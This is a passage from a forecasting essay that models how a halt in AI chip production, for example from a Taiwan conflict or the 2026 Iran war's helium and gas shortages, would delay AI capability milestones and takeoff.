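Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, and E is the computing power used for experiments. A, λ and β have the same meaning as in Jones's equation, but experiments take the place of researchers. The rest follows in three steps:

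1. The growth rate of Y is γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent.
2. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If software improved any faster, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for.
3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the computing budget, both grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of Y is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

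Horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant in this model. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of horizons.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same software, so differences in their horizons mostly come from computing power. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each family and benchmark over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of training compute, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of data. The curve flattens a little for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive. The assumption that matters most for a halt is that software progress slows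 when computing power stops growing, and this test can't check it because it holds software fixed.

The researchers then used OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower growth in computing power from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that can do one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them with 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more, as they are whenever growth slows. If the flattening for large models is real, the delays are longer still. For one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years instead of two.

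These delays assume that the slowdown lasts, so they don't apply to a one-year halt after which growth returns to normal.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model that includes human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of computing power cuts the horizon's growth rate by about 45 percent. Since the relationship is linear, stopping growth in computing power would cut it by about 90 percent. However, this version leaves out AI researchers, whose numbers can rise without new chips when software improves. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

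### When software can improve on the same chips

Davidson and Houlden (2025) model such an acceleration, starting from the point at which AI does all AI research. Tadepalli lists their estimate of the returns to research effort, which is based on computer vision, as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips would speed up at the central estimate but slow down at the bottom of the range.

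The AI Futures Model includes both the computing power that experiments need and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In some simulations, taste improves so quickly that takeoff lasts only months, while in others progress stalls until more chips arrive.

Much of the disagreement is over how far AI researchers could get without more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers can't find out which of their ideas work unless they can test them. He uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

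labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses the same rule to estimate that tripling computing power each year raises research input about 1.6-fold. If computing power stayed flat for a year, a laboratory would need about 2.5 times as much research labor to make up the difference.

The rule also makes it harder for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but research becomes only 1.46 times as fast unless experiments also become more efficient. For progress to accelerate, the returns to research effort would have to exceed about 1.8, rather than 1. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is well below that threshold, while Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, which Tadepalli also lists, is just above it.

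The exponents are very uncertain. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well labor can replace computing power in AI research range from not at all to quite easily.

Evidence from inside an AI company hasn't settled the dispute. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. But training is only part of research computing, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments. When he allows for this, his estimate of AI's share falls below half.

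According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In any case, Anthropic was adding chips quickly at the time, so the absence of a bottleneck is only weak evidence about what would happen if the chips stopped coming.

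### A one-year halt in both models

The table shows how late a milestone would be if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, stayed flat for one year, and then resumed its old growth rate from where it stopped. It uses an illustrative λ of 0.5. For the model by Whitfill and colleagues, λ/β is 0.95, which they cite as an estimate for OpenAI.

| Milestone originally due | Whitfill and colleagues, proportional rule | Whitfill and colleagues, gradual software slowdown | Software alone |
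|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months after the halt begins | 12 months late | 7 months late | 3 weeks late |
| 1 year after | 12 months late | 8 months late | 3 months late |
| 5 years after | 12 months late | 11 months late | 11 months late |

Under the proportional rule, every milestone comes a year late because the rule assumes that software progress stops as soon as computing power stops growing. In a full halt, software progress would slow more gradually. The equation in Whitfill and colleagues' paper implies that after a year without new chips, software would still be improving at about 69 percent of its old speed. They consider the rule's assumption a fair approximation because software progress normally adjusts within months, but it adjusts that quickly only while computing power is growing fast. The third column allows for the slower adjustment during a halt.

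The last column uses Ord's equation and assumes that better software is enough to reach the milestone. Progress at any given level of software is then proportional to C^λ, so the milestone arrives once C^λ, added up over time, reaches a fixed total. In a normal year, C^λ averages about 1.27 times its starting value. During a halt it stays at its starting value, so a year's worth of progress takes about 15 months. If λ were 1, a milestone one year away would be delayed by six months instead of three.

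This delay doesn't depend on whether the returns to research effort are above or below 1. The returns affect when the milestone was originally due, but forecasters who disagree about them can still agree on how long a halt would delay a milestone due on a given date.

Whether the milestone also requires a larger training run matters more. If it depends on effective compute, and software was improving 2.4-fold a year when the halt began, a milestone due in a year arrives about seven months late even with returns of 1.2. That is close to the eight-month delay in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

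The models differ much more if production never recovers. After five years without new chips, software progress slows to about 30 percent of its original speed in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, but speeds up to about 157 percent in a model with returns of 1.2 and fully automated research. Both figures assume that no chips break.

### What the 2026 trend shows

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023.

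Horizons have grown faster even though the continuous growth rate of chip sales has roughly halved since 2023. If horizons simply followed chip sales, their doubling time would have become about twice as long.

But chip sales are a poor measure of the computing power in Whitfill and colleagues' model, because the leading laboratories' share of the world's chips is growing. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If spending grows fourfold a year and each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power every year, Anthropic's computing power grows about fivefold a year.

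Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's computing power and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. If the same holds for Anthropic, fivefold growth implies that its time horizons double about every five months. This would explain only part of the speedup. The calculation is rough because the spending includes computing used to serve customers and the price of renting chips has risen.

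The rest of the speedup could come from AI helping with research, but there are other explanations. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing power for running models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute may have helped Anthropic's Mythos model get ahead of the trend. A one-time increase like this would bring progress forward without permanently raising the growth rate.

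The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. It is less clear whether the trend reflects real research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

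The 2026 trend is good evidence against using chip sales to predict capabilities, but it can't show what a halt would do, because the leading laboratories' computing power grew quickly throughout the period. For a one-year halt and a milestone that had been a year away, a central estimate of eight months' delay, with a range of three to twelve months, seems reasonable.

### Halts before and during takeoff

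A halt before takeoff delays takeoff, but laboratories keep improving their software during the halt. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, software becomes about twice as efficient during the halt, compared with 2.4 times as efficient in a normal year. If takeoff starts at a fixed level of effective compute and was due one year after the halt began, it starts eight months late. Laboratories then have about a quarter fewer chips than they would have had at the original start date, but their software is about a third more efficient.

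This could lead to a faster takeoff if chips return quickly, since each new chip would run more AI researchers than with the older software. If chip output returns to its old trend, the stock of chips grows almost fivefold in the following year instead of 2.5-fold. In the software-only model, a takeoff that began as production resumed would then last about ten months instead of a year. If output resumes only at its old level, takeoff isn't faster and may begin more slowly, because laboratories have fewer chips and have already used up some of the easier software ideas.

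In some simulation runs, a single halt should make takeoff both start later and go faster. A forecaster who simulates the start and length of takeoff separately would miss this connection.

A production halt during takeoff slows research directly, but a short takeoff may be nearly over before the shortage has much effect. In the software-only model, a halt at the start of a six-month takeoff delays its end by about three weeks. Chips already on their way to data centers could shorten that delay.

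Damage to installed chips is more serious because it takes effect immediately. If half of them were destroyed at the start of a one-year takeoff, the takeoff would finish about four months late, even if the remaining stock kept growing at the normal rate. If chip production also stopped for a year, the delay would be about eight months. Both delays would be longer if the final milestone needed a larger training run.

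## A conflict over Taiwan

A conflict over Taiwan is the most likely cause of a long halt in AI chip production, because nearly every leading AI chip passes through the island before it reaches a data center. The size and length of the halt would depend on what China did. Inspecting ships might barely affect chip exports, while an invasion could stop most of the world's AI chip production for years.

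### From wafer to server

Factories make AI chips by printing patterns on silicon wafers and then cutting the wafers into dies. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI, and almost all of them come from Taiwan. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, a report by Yadav and Reason for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, puts TSMC's share of ASML's machines at about half.

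Packaging probably depends on Taiwan even more. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from about 15,000 two years earlier. Nearly all of this capacity is in Taiwan, where TSMC is still adding more. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

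High-bandwidth memory comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, so most of it has to cross the sea before TSMC can attach it to the dies. Micron, the third large producer, is American but also makes memory in Taiwan.

Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the finished chips on boards and assemble most of the world's AI servers. They do much of this work outside Taiwan, in countries such as Mexico and the United States, so the share of servers assembled in Taiwan is smaller than the share assembled by Taiwanese companies. Assembly lines are much easier to move than chip factories.

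### Quarantine

In a customs quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and search ships bound for Taiwan while claiming to enforce Chinese law. At an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025), the retired admiral Scott Swift explained that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, isn't an act of war. A quarantine therefore gives China more room to act and other countries less reason to respond with force.

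A conflict over Taiwan might not reduce the supply of chips at all. *Coercive Annexation of Taiwan by the People's Republic of China* (Franklin, 2024) presents a report by Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson, who suggest that China could let food, fuel, chipmaking materials and finished chips through. Foreign companies that rely on Taiwan would then have a reason to urge their governments to accept the new situation.

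Ships might stay away even if China let them pass, because insurers are wary of covering uncertain risks. Some merchant ships delayed trips to Kaohsiung, Taiwan's largest port, during Chinese military exercises in August 2022. Taiwan could still export finished chips by plane, but it needs ships to import coal and gas.

Fuel is Taiwan's main weakness. Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy and reportedly has less than two months of coal and natural gas for its power plants, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. The island's stocks of crude oil and food would last about six months.

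The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, simulated a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan's fuel imports in a 2025 exercise called "Energy Siege." Teams played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and other allies over several simulated months, as China slowed the imports with paperwork, cyberattacks and disinformation. According to Fox News, the exercise found that a long squeeze on natural gas could cripple Taiwan's electrical grid. The foundation's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) concludes that China's advantage would shrink if Taiwan withstood the first wave of pressure. This suggests that chip production would depend heavily on how much fuel Taiwan had stored.

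### Blockade

In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham report on 26 war games that CSIS ran to study a blockade of Taiwan. The designers first calculated that if nothing got through, Taiwan would run out of coal in the ninth week and its electricity production would fall to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. By week 26 it would also have run out of oil, and production would be down to 16 percent. At 20 percent, all manufacturing stops, including chip production, according to a news report quoted in Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity* (2025).

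Electricity production in week eight was still at 80 percent when Taiwan had built up stocks in advance, but it had fallen to 20 percent when Taiwan had shifted from coal and nuclear power toward gas.

Convoys also helped in a game where China attacked ships offshore and the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys from nearby Japanese islands. Electricity production fell as low as 35 percent but recovered fully by the end of the 20-week game. But the two allies lost more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. The designers also warn that Taiwan would struggle to maintain its electricity supply if China bombed the grid itself, because neighbors could not send help over land.

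A blockade may escalate into fighting. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that players could choose how far to escalate in five of the games, and most seemed reluctant to escalate at all. But they made small escalations to send signals, the other side responded with its own, and the navies fired on each other in all five games. These results are a good reason not to assume that every blockade would leave the chip factories unharmed, though, like the results of the AI 2027 team's exercises, they aren't probabilities.

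If China closed Taiwan's ports and airspace, chip exports would stop on the first day. Factories could keep working for a while and store their output, so a blockade of a few weeks would mostly delay shipments. A long power cut would do more damage, since it would probably ruin many of the wafers on the production line. After the power returned, customers might wait about four months for the first new chips while the line refilled.

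For example, suppose a blockade lasts 20 weeks and the factories stop after the first month. They lose almost four months of output during the blockade and up to four more from ruined wafers. Repairs and tests take another month or so, so the total loss could reach about nine months of production.

### How an invasion could stop the factories

An invasion might begin far from TSMC's factories. Yadav and Reason cite an analysis in which China first takes Kinmen and other islands near its coast, then takes the Penghu islands, and then attacks the main island. Chip exports might continue during the first stage, although shipping companies and foreign engineers would probably start to leave.

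TSMC's factories could stop working even if no missile hit them. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force," because the company needs constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (Hunter, 2023) quotes this remark and reports that Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, agrees. He says all chip factories in Taiwan need regular deliveries of spare parts, gases and chemicals from abroad. Yadav and Reason add that ASML's machines might not run properly for even a day without someone to look after them.

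Taiwan could also disable the factories itself. American military writers proposed in 2021 that it threaten to destroy them to deter an invasion. Yadav and Reason doubt that this would work, because China wants Taiwan for political reasons and the threat would be hard to believe. They consider quiet sabotage more credible, such as workers damaging the photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. A third option would be to evacuate the engineers who know how to run the factories, but someone would have to identify the right people and get them out during a war.

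China might instead gain control of TSMC without a fight. Collins and Erickson imagine a deal in which China lifts a quarantine in return for a controlling stake in the company. Worldwide chip production could continue, but American AI companies might still lose their supply, either because China kept the best chips or because the United States and its allies imposed sanctions. A forecaster would need to estimate each country's supply separately.

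### What could replace Taiwan's production

TSMC's factories in Arizona are the most direct replacement. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the first factory has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use this class of process, but some newer chips from Google and AMD need the 3-nanometer process. The second factory should start using that process in volume in the second half of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that machines for the second factory would start to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026, and those for a third in September 2027.

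TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the planned total at 12 chip factories and packaging plants. TSMC only broke ground on the fifth chip factory on December 4, 2026, and hasn't given a date for its first chips.

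Packaging is the weaker part of the Arizona plan. TSMC started early construction of its first packaging plant there in 2026, and Dataquest's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* projects output by 2028, with the American company Amkor doing the final stage. If a war broke out before then, the Arizona factories could make dies for AI chips but would have few places to package them.

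Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but they can't manufacture designs made for TSMC without changes. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says that one company's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's in a shortage. Engineers would have to adapt each design to the new factory's rules, make new photomasks and find out why the first chips failed.

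The number of wafers may be less of a problem. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used roughly 400,000 advanced logic wafers, 12 percent of total production, and factories outside Taiwan produced nearly that many. Those factories could have met most of the AI industry's needs that year if phone and computer makers had given up their share, every design had worked in every factory and packaging had been available. None of these conditions would hold in the first months of a war, but governments and AI companies could work toward all three. AI chip production has grown a lot since 2025, so the same factories would now cover a smaller share of it.

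Taiwan's share of advanced chip production should fall during the 2030s. According to an industry estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*, the United States will make 28 percent of chips below 10 nanometers by 2032 and Taiwan will make 47 percent. A war in 2033 could therefore remove a much smaller share of supply than one in 2027, if enough packaging plants had also opened outside Taiwan by then.

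### How long recovery would take

Published estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to 15 years, mostly because they measure the recovery of different things.

| Estimate | What has to recover | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Report cited in the Taiwan essay | Other companies' technology catches up with TSMC's | 20 months |
| Collins and Erickson, fast program | New production lines replace those in Taiwan | 2–3 years at least |
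| Collins and Erickson, more realistic | The same, with suppliers and trained workers | 5 years |
| Ted Sanders | Nvidia moves to Samsung and regains its old volume | A handful of years |
| Discussion cited in the Taiwan essay | The world's whole microprocessor industry | About 15 years |

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports the first estimate, which concerns the quality of the best chips rather than their number. Even if Samsung matched TSMC's process in 20 months, it might still make only a small fraction of the chips the world had lost.

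Sanders gave his estimate in 2023, in reply to a critic of the probabilities that he and Ari Allyn-Feuer had published. The critic pointed out that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and had recently made Nvidia's leading graphics chips, so AI progress could surely continue without TSMC. Sanders agreed that it could but expected a delay of a handful of years. Nvidia would have to bid for space in Samsung's factories, Samsung would have to get out of contracts with other customers, and engineers would have to adapt the designs. Companies would then need to build new factories for TSMC's other customers while investors couldn't tell whether the war would spread.

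In 2023 Sanders doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple for factory space. This is less of an obstacle now that AI companies have far more money. But he also noted that Nvidia might already dominate production at both TSMC and Samsung by the 2030s, in which case it would have no spare capacity at Samsung to move to.

TSMC's experience abroad suggests that three to five years is realistic for new factories. The company announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and reached volume production more than four years later. It completed the building for the second in 2025 but doesn't expect volume production until 2027. An earlier American factory, WaferTech, took four years to run normally, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. Once the machines are in place, testing the production line and raising output can take up to a year, according to TrendForce (2025), and longer for the most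 advanced chips, which need more than 1,000 steps.

All three factories could call on experienced engineers from Taiwan, who might not be available after an invasion. But governments would be in much more of a hurry, and ASML could send new machines to the replacement factories instead of Taiwan.

The 15-year estimate assumes that Taiwan's whole chip industry disappears, including specialized suppliers that factories elsewhere also depend on. Replacing it would cost trillions of dollars, and engineers abroad would have to rediscover methods that TSMC keeps secret. But the estimate was made before TSMC's first Arizona factory reached volume production. That factory's yield is now about the same as that of TSMC's factories in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*, so at least some of the knowledge already exists outside Taiwan.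 AI chip production would also probably recover well before the whole industry, since AI companies and governments would pay very high prices for the chips.

### The cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of GDP (Insurance Journal, February 2026). Its earlier estimates were $10 trillion for a war and $5 trillion for a blockade, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). These losses are many times the value of the chips because so many other industries need them. Industries that use chips directly produce nearly $6 trillion a year, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*.

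Bloomberg estimates that the first year of a war would reduce GDP by 40 percent in Taiwan, 23 percent in South Korea, 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. A collapse of that size in South Korea could interrupt the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips from the Arizona factories would also need.

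The research firm Rhodium Group put the cost of a blockade at $2 trillion, less than half of Bloomberg's figure. Rhodium acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*, that crucial data on chip supply chains aren't public and that the knock-on effects are very hard to estimate. Even a $2 trillion loss would probably make it harder for AI companies to raise money for new factories and data centers, so a forecaster who counts only the missing chips will underestimate the damage.

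### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases below are judgments based on this evidence. The last column gives the total loss in months of normal AI chip production, which is the share of production lost multiplied by how long the loss lasts.

| Case | What happens | Share of world AI chip supply lost | Duration | Months of production lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A quarantine or short blockade, with the power still on | 50% | 2 months | 1 |
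| Middle | A five-month blockade that shuts the factories but leaves them intact | 90% | 9 months | 8 |
| High | An invasion that destroys or disables the factories | 95% at first, falling steadily to zero | 5 years | 29 |

The two months in the low case match a war game described in Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* and run by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The middle case uses the 20 weeks of the CSIS games and the time needed to refill the production line. The high case uses Collins and Erickson's more realistic recovery time. Its initial loss is larger because a war might also interrupt the supply of Korean memory chips or leave the Arizona factories without support from Taiwan.

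The high case depends heavily on the recovery time. If production recovered in 20 months, an invasion would eliminate about 10 months of production, little more than in the middle case. If recovery took 15 years, the loss would be about 86 months. For a war in the early 2030s, an initial loss of about 50 percent may be more realistic, which would reduce the total loss in the five-year case from 29 months of production to 15.

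All these figures compare supply with its level just before the conflict. Since AI chip production would otherwise have kept growing, the shortfall relative to the earlier trend would be larger, especially in the high case. A simulation should also let some blockades escalate to the high case, because the CSIS games escalated easily.

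## The 2026 Iran war and other partial supply disruptions

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 cut off almost a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and about a third of Taiwan's natural gas imports. Iranian drones also knocked out Amazon data centers in two countries. AI chip production still kept growing, so the war is a useful test of how much disruption the industry can absorb.

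### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. A fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas had passed through the strait, according to Tan's *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (2026). A ceasefire later collapsed, and the United States has blockaded Iranian ports since July 14. In the latest count, reported on December 3 in EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026), crossings by ships with their tracking signals on had fallen to 6% of the prewar level.

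Such counts exaggerate the loss of oil, because many tankers now switch off their tracking signals. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) puts tracked tanker traffic in early October 99 percent below its earlier average, but also cites an estimate that crude oil exports through the strait were only about 40 percent below normal. A forecaster who used the traffic figure would have overstated the loss of oil more than twofold.

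Gas exports suffered more lasting damage. Iranian missiles hit Qatar's main export plant on March 18 and 19, after a drone strike had already shut it down. The missiles damaged two of its 14 production units, which account for 17 percent of the country's export capacity, and the state gas company expects repairs to take three to five years, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). The undamaged units could restart much sooner, but the company's chief executive said in The Express Tribune's *Iran attacks wipe out 17% of Qatar’s LNG capacity* (2026) that the fighting would have to stop first.

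### Helium

Helium is mostly a byproduct of natural gas, and Qatar produced about 30 percent of the world's supply. Chip factories use it to carry heat away during manufacturing. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a physicist who says neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwanese chipmakers got nearly 88 percent of their rare gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier.

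Even so, there is no sign that any major factory cut its output. In mid-May, *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided "broad" production disruptions. That wording doesn't rule out small cuts, which companies have little reason to advertise. But in November a chemist told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any plant shutting down.

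Recycling helped a great deal. According to Hutcheson, TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. A factory that recovers 85 percent buys only 15 percent of what it uses, so a tank holding one month's total use would last more than six months without a delivery.

Chipmakers also found new suppliers. By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The United States and Canada had produced 46 percent of the world's helium in 2025, so there was a large supply for buyers to compete for.

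The extra cost was small compared with the value of the chips. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Japan's largest industrial gas supplier raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin. TSMC warned in April that higher prices for gases and chemicals might reduce its profitability, but its gross margin rose from 66.2 to 67.7 percent in the next quarter.

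Governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). The United States had sold its national reserve in 2024, and in October 2026 it declared helium a critical material, which makes producers eligible for more federal financing (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

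Asian chipmakers now depend heavily on American helium, so a second disruption could hurt them more than the first. Qatar, the United States and Canada together produced about 79 percent of the world's supply in 2025. ChemXplore's *QatarEnergy* (2026) estimates that the missile damage alone removed about 14 percent of Qatar's helium exports, or roughly 4 percent of world supply, so most of the missing helium could return once the plant restarts and the strait reopens.

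### Taiwan's gas supply

Gas was a more urgent problem than helium, because Taiwan burns it to generate about half its electricity and can store very little. Taiwan had 11 days of reserves, compared with about three weeks in Japan and at least 52 days in South Korea (Taipei Times, 2026). Qatar had supplied 34 percent of Taiwan's liquefied gas in 2025, enough to generate about 16 percent of its electricity, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026).

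No Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that the United States delivered 1.33 million tons from March to May, up from 0.44 million tons in the same months of 2025. The increase equaled about half of what Qatar had delivered from January to March. Taiwan bought more gas elsewhere and burned more coal, of which it keeps a 40-day reserve. It also paid much more for gas, because the Asian benchmark price rose from about $10 to above $25 before settling around $20.

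In May, Taiwan's government said that there had been no power shortages and that it had secured enough gas through September, according to Energy Connects' *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). An 11-day reserve was enough because Taiwan's ports were open and gas was already on its way by sea. A Chinese blockade would also keep out American gas and imported coal, so this success is weak evidence that Taiwan could keep its factories running during one.

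### Attacks on data centers

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another struck near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. In April, a second group of data centers in Bahrain went down, which took Amazon's cloud service there completely offline.

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon said on September 15 it couldn't restore the data and resources held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. (A zone is a group of data centers built to keep working if another group fails.) Amazon was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. It therefore seems safer for a forecast to assume that chips in a bombed data center are lost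 for at least a year than that they will be running again within weeks.

Zones protect customers from a single fire or power cut, but a drone attack can hit several zones. The damage in Bahrain was more than the system could withstand. Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach.

The lost computing power was probably small compared with what Amazon was adding elsewhere. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. An AI laboratory with most of its chips in a few large sites would find it harder to move its work. At the end of 2025, a site the size of Colossus 1 would have held only about 2 percent of the world's working AI chips, but a laboratory that depended on it could have lost a quarter of its computing power overnight.

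The strikes may also discourage companies from building in the Gulf. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the long outage as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar AI ambitions. If investors build the same data centers in safer countries instead, the world would get that computing power later rather than lose it permanently.

### Whether chip sales or AI progress slowed

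TSMC's results show no slowdown. In April the company expected its 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30 percent in dollars. In July it raised this to slightly above 40 percent and forecast at most $45.8 billion for the third quarter, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026) reports that actual third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, up 41.2 percent from a year earlier.

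Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to November 2026. Chips ship 16 weeks after their dies are made, so most of the chips Nvidia sold in the quarter ending that month probably contained dies made between April and July, when Qatari helium was already unavailable.

A small loss of production can go unnoticed in revenue figures, especially when prices are rising. If the war had cut TSMC's third-quarter output by 3 percent, the company's 41 percent revenue growth would have been about 46 percent without that loss, and nobody outside the company could have told the difference. But a loss that small hardly matters for takeoff. With the stock of AI chips growing 2.5-fold a year, a 3 percent shortfall puts it about 12 days behind.

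AI progress didn't slow down either. In November, almost nine months into the war, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Capabilities are a weaker test of the war's effect than chip sales, because new chips take months to reach data centers and labs then need time to train models on them. A shortage that began in the spring might barely have affected the models released by autumn.

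### Earlier disruptions

In March, Hutcheson (2026) predicted in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* that the helium shortage would have little effect on chip sales. He based this on nine earlier disasters, one of which removed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. In the twelve months after a disaster, chip sales averaged just under 1 percent above their five-year trend.

His prediction has held up well so far, but the comparison has two weaknesses. An average over nine disasters can hide one bad case. Hutcheson's trend is also a centered moving average, which includes the years after each disaster, so a lasting loss would lower the trend too and be harder to see.

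Individual cases show more variation.

| Disruption | What stopped | Recovery | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese earthquake, March 2011 | Renesas's Naka factory, which made chips for cars | Restarted after about 3 months, back to its old output after more than 6 | Carmakers cut production |
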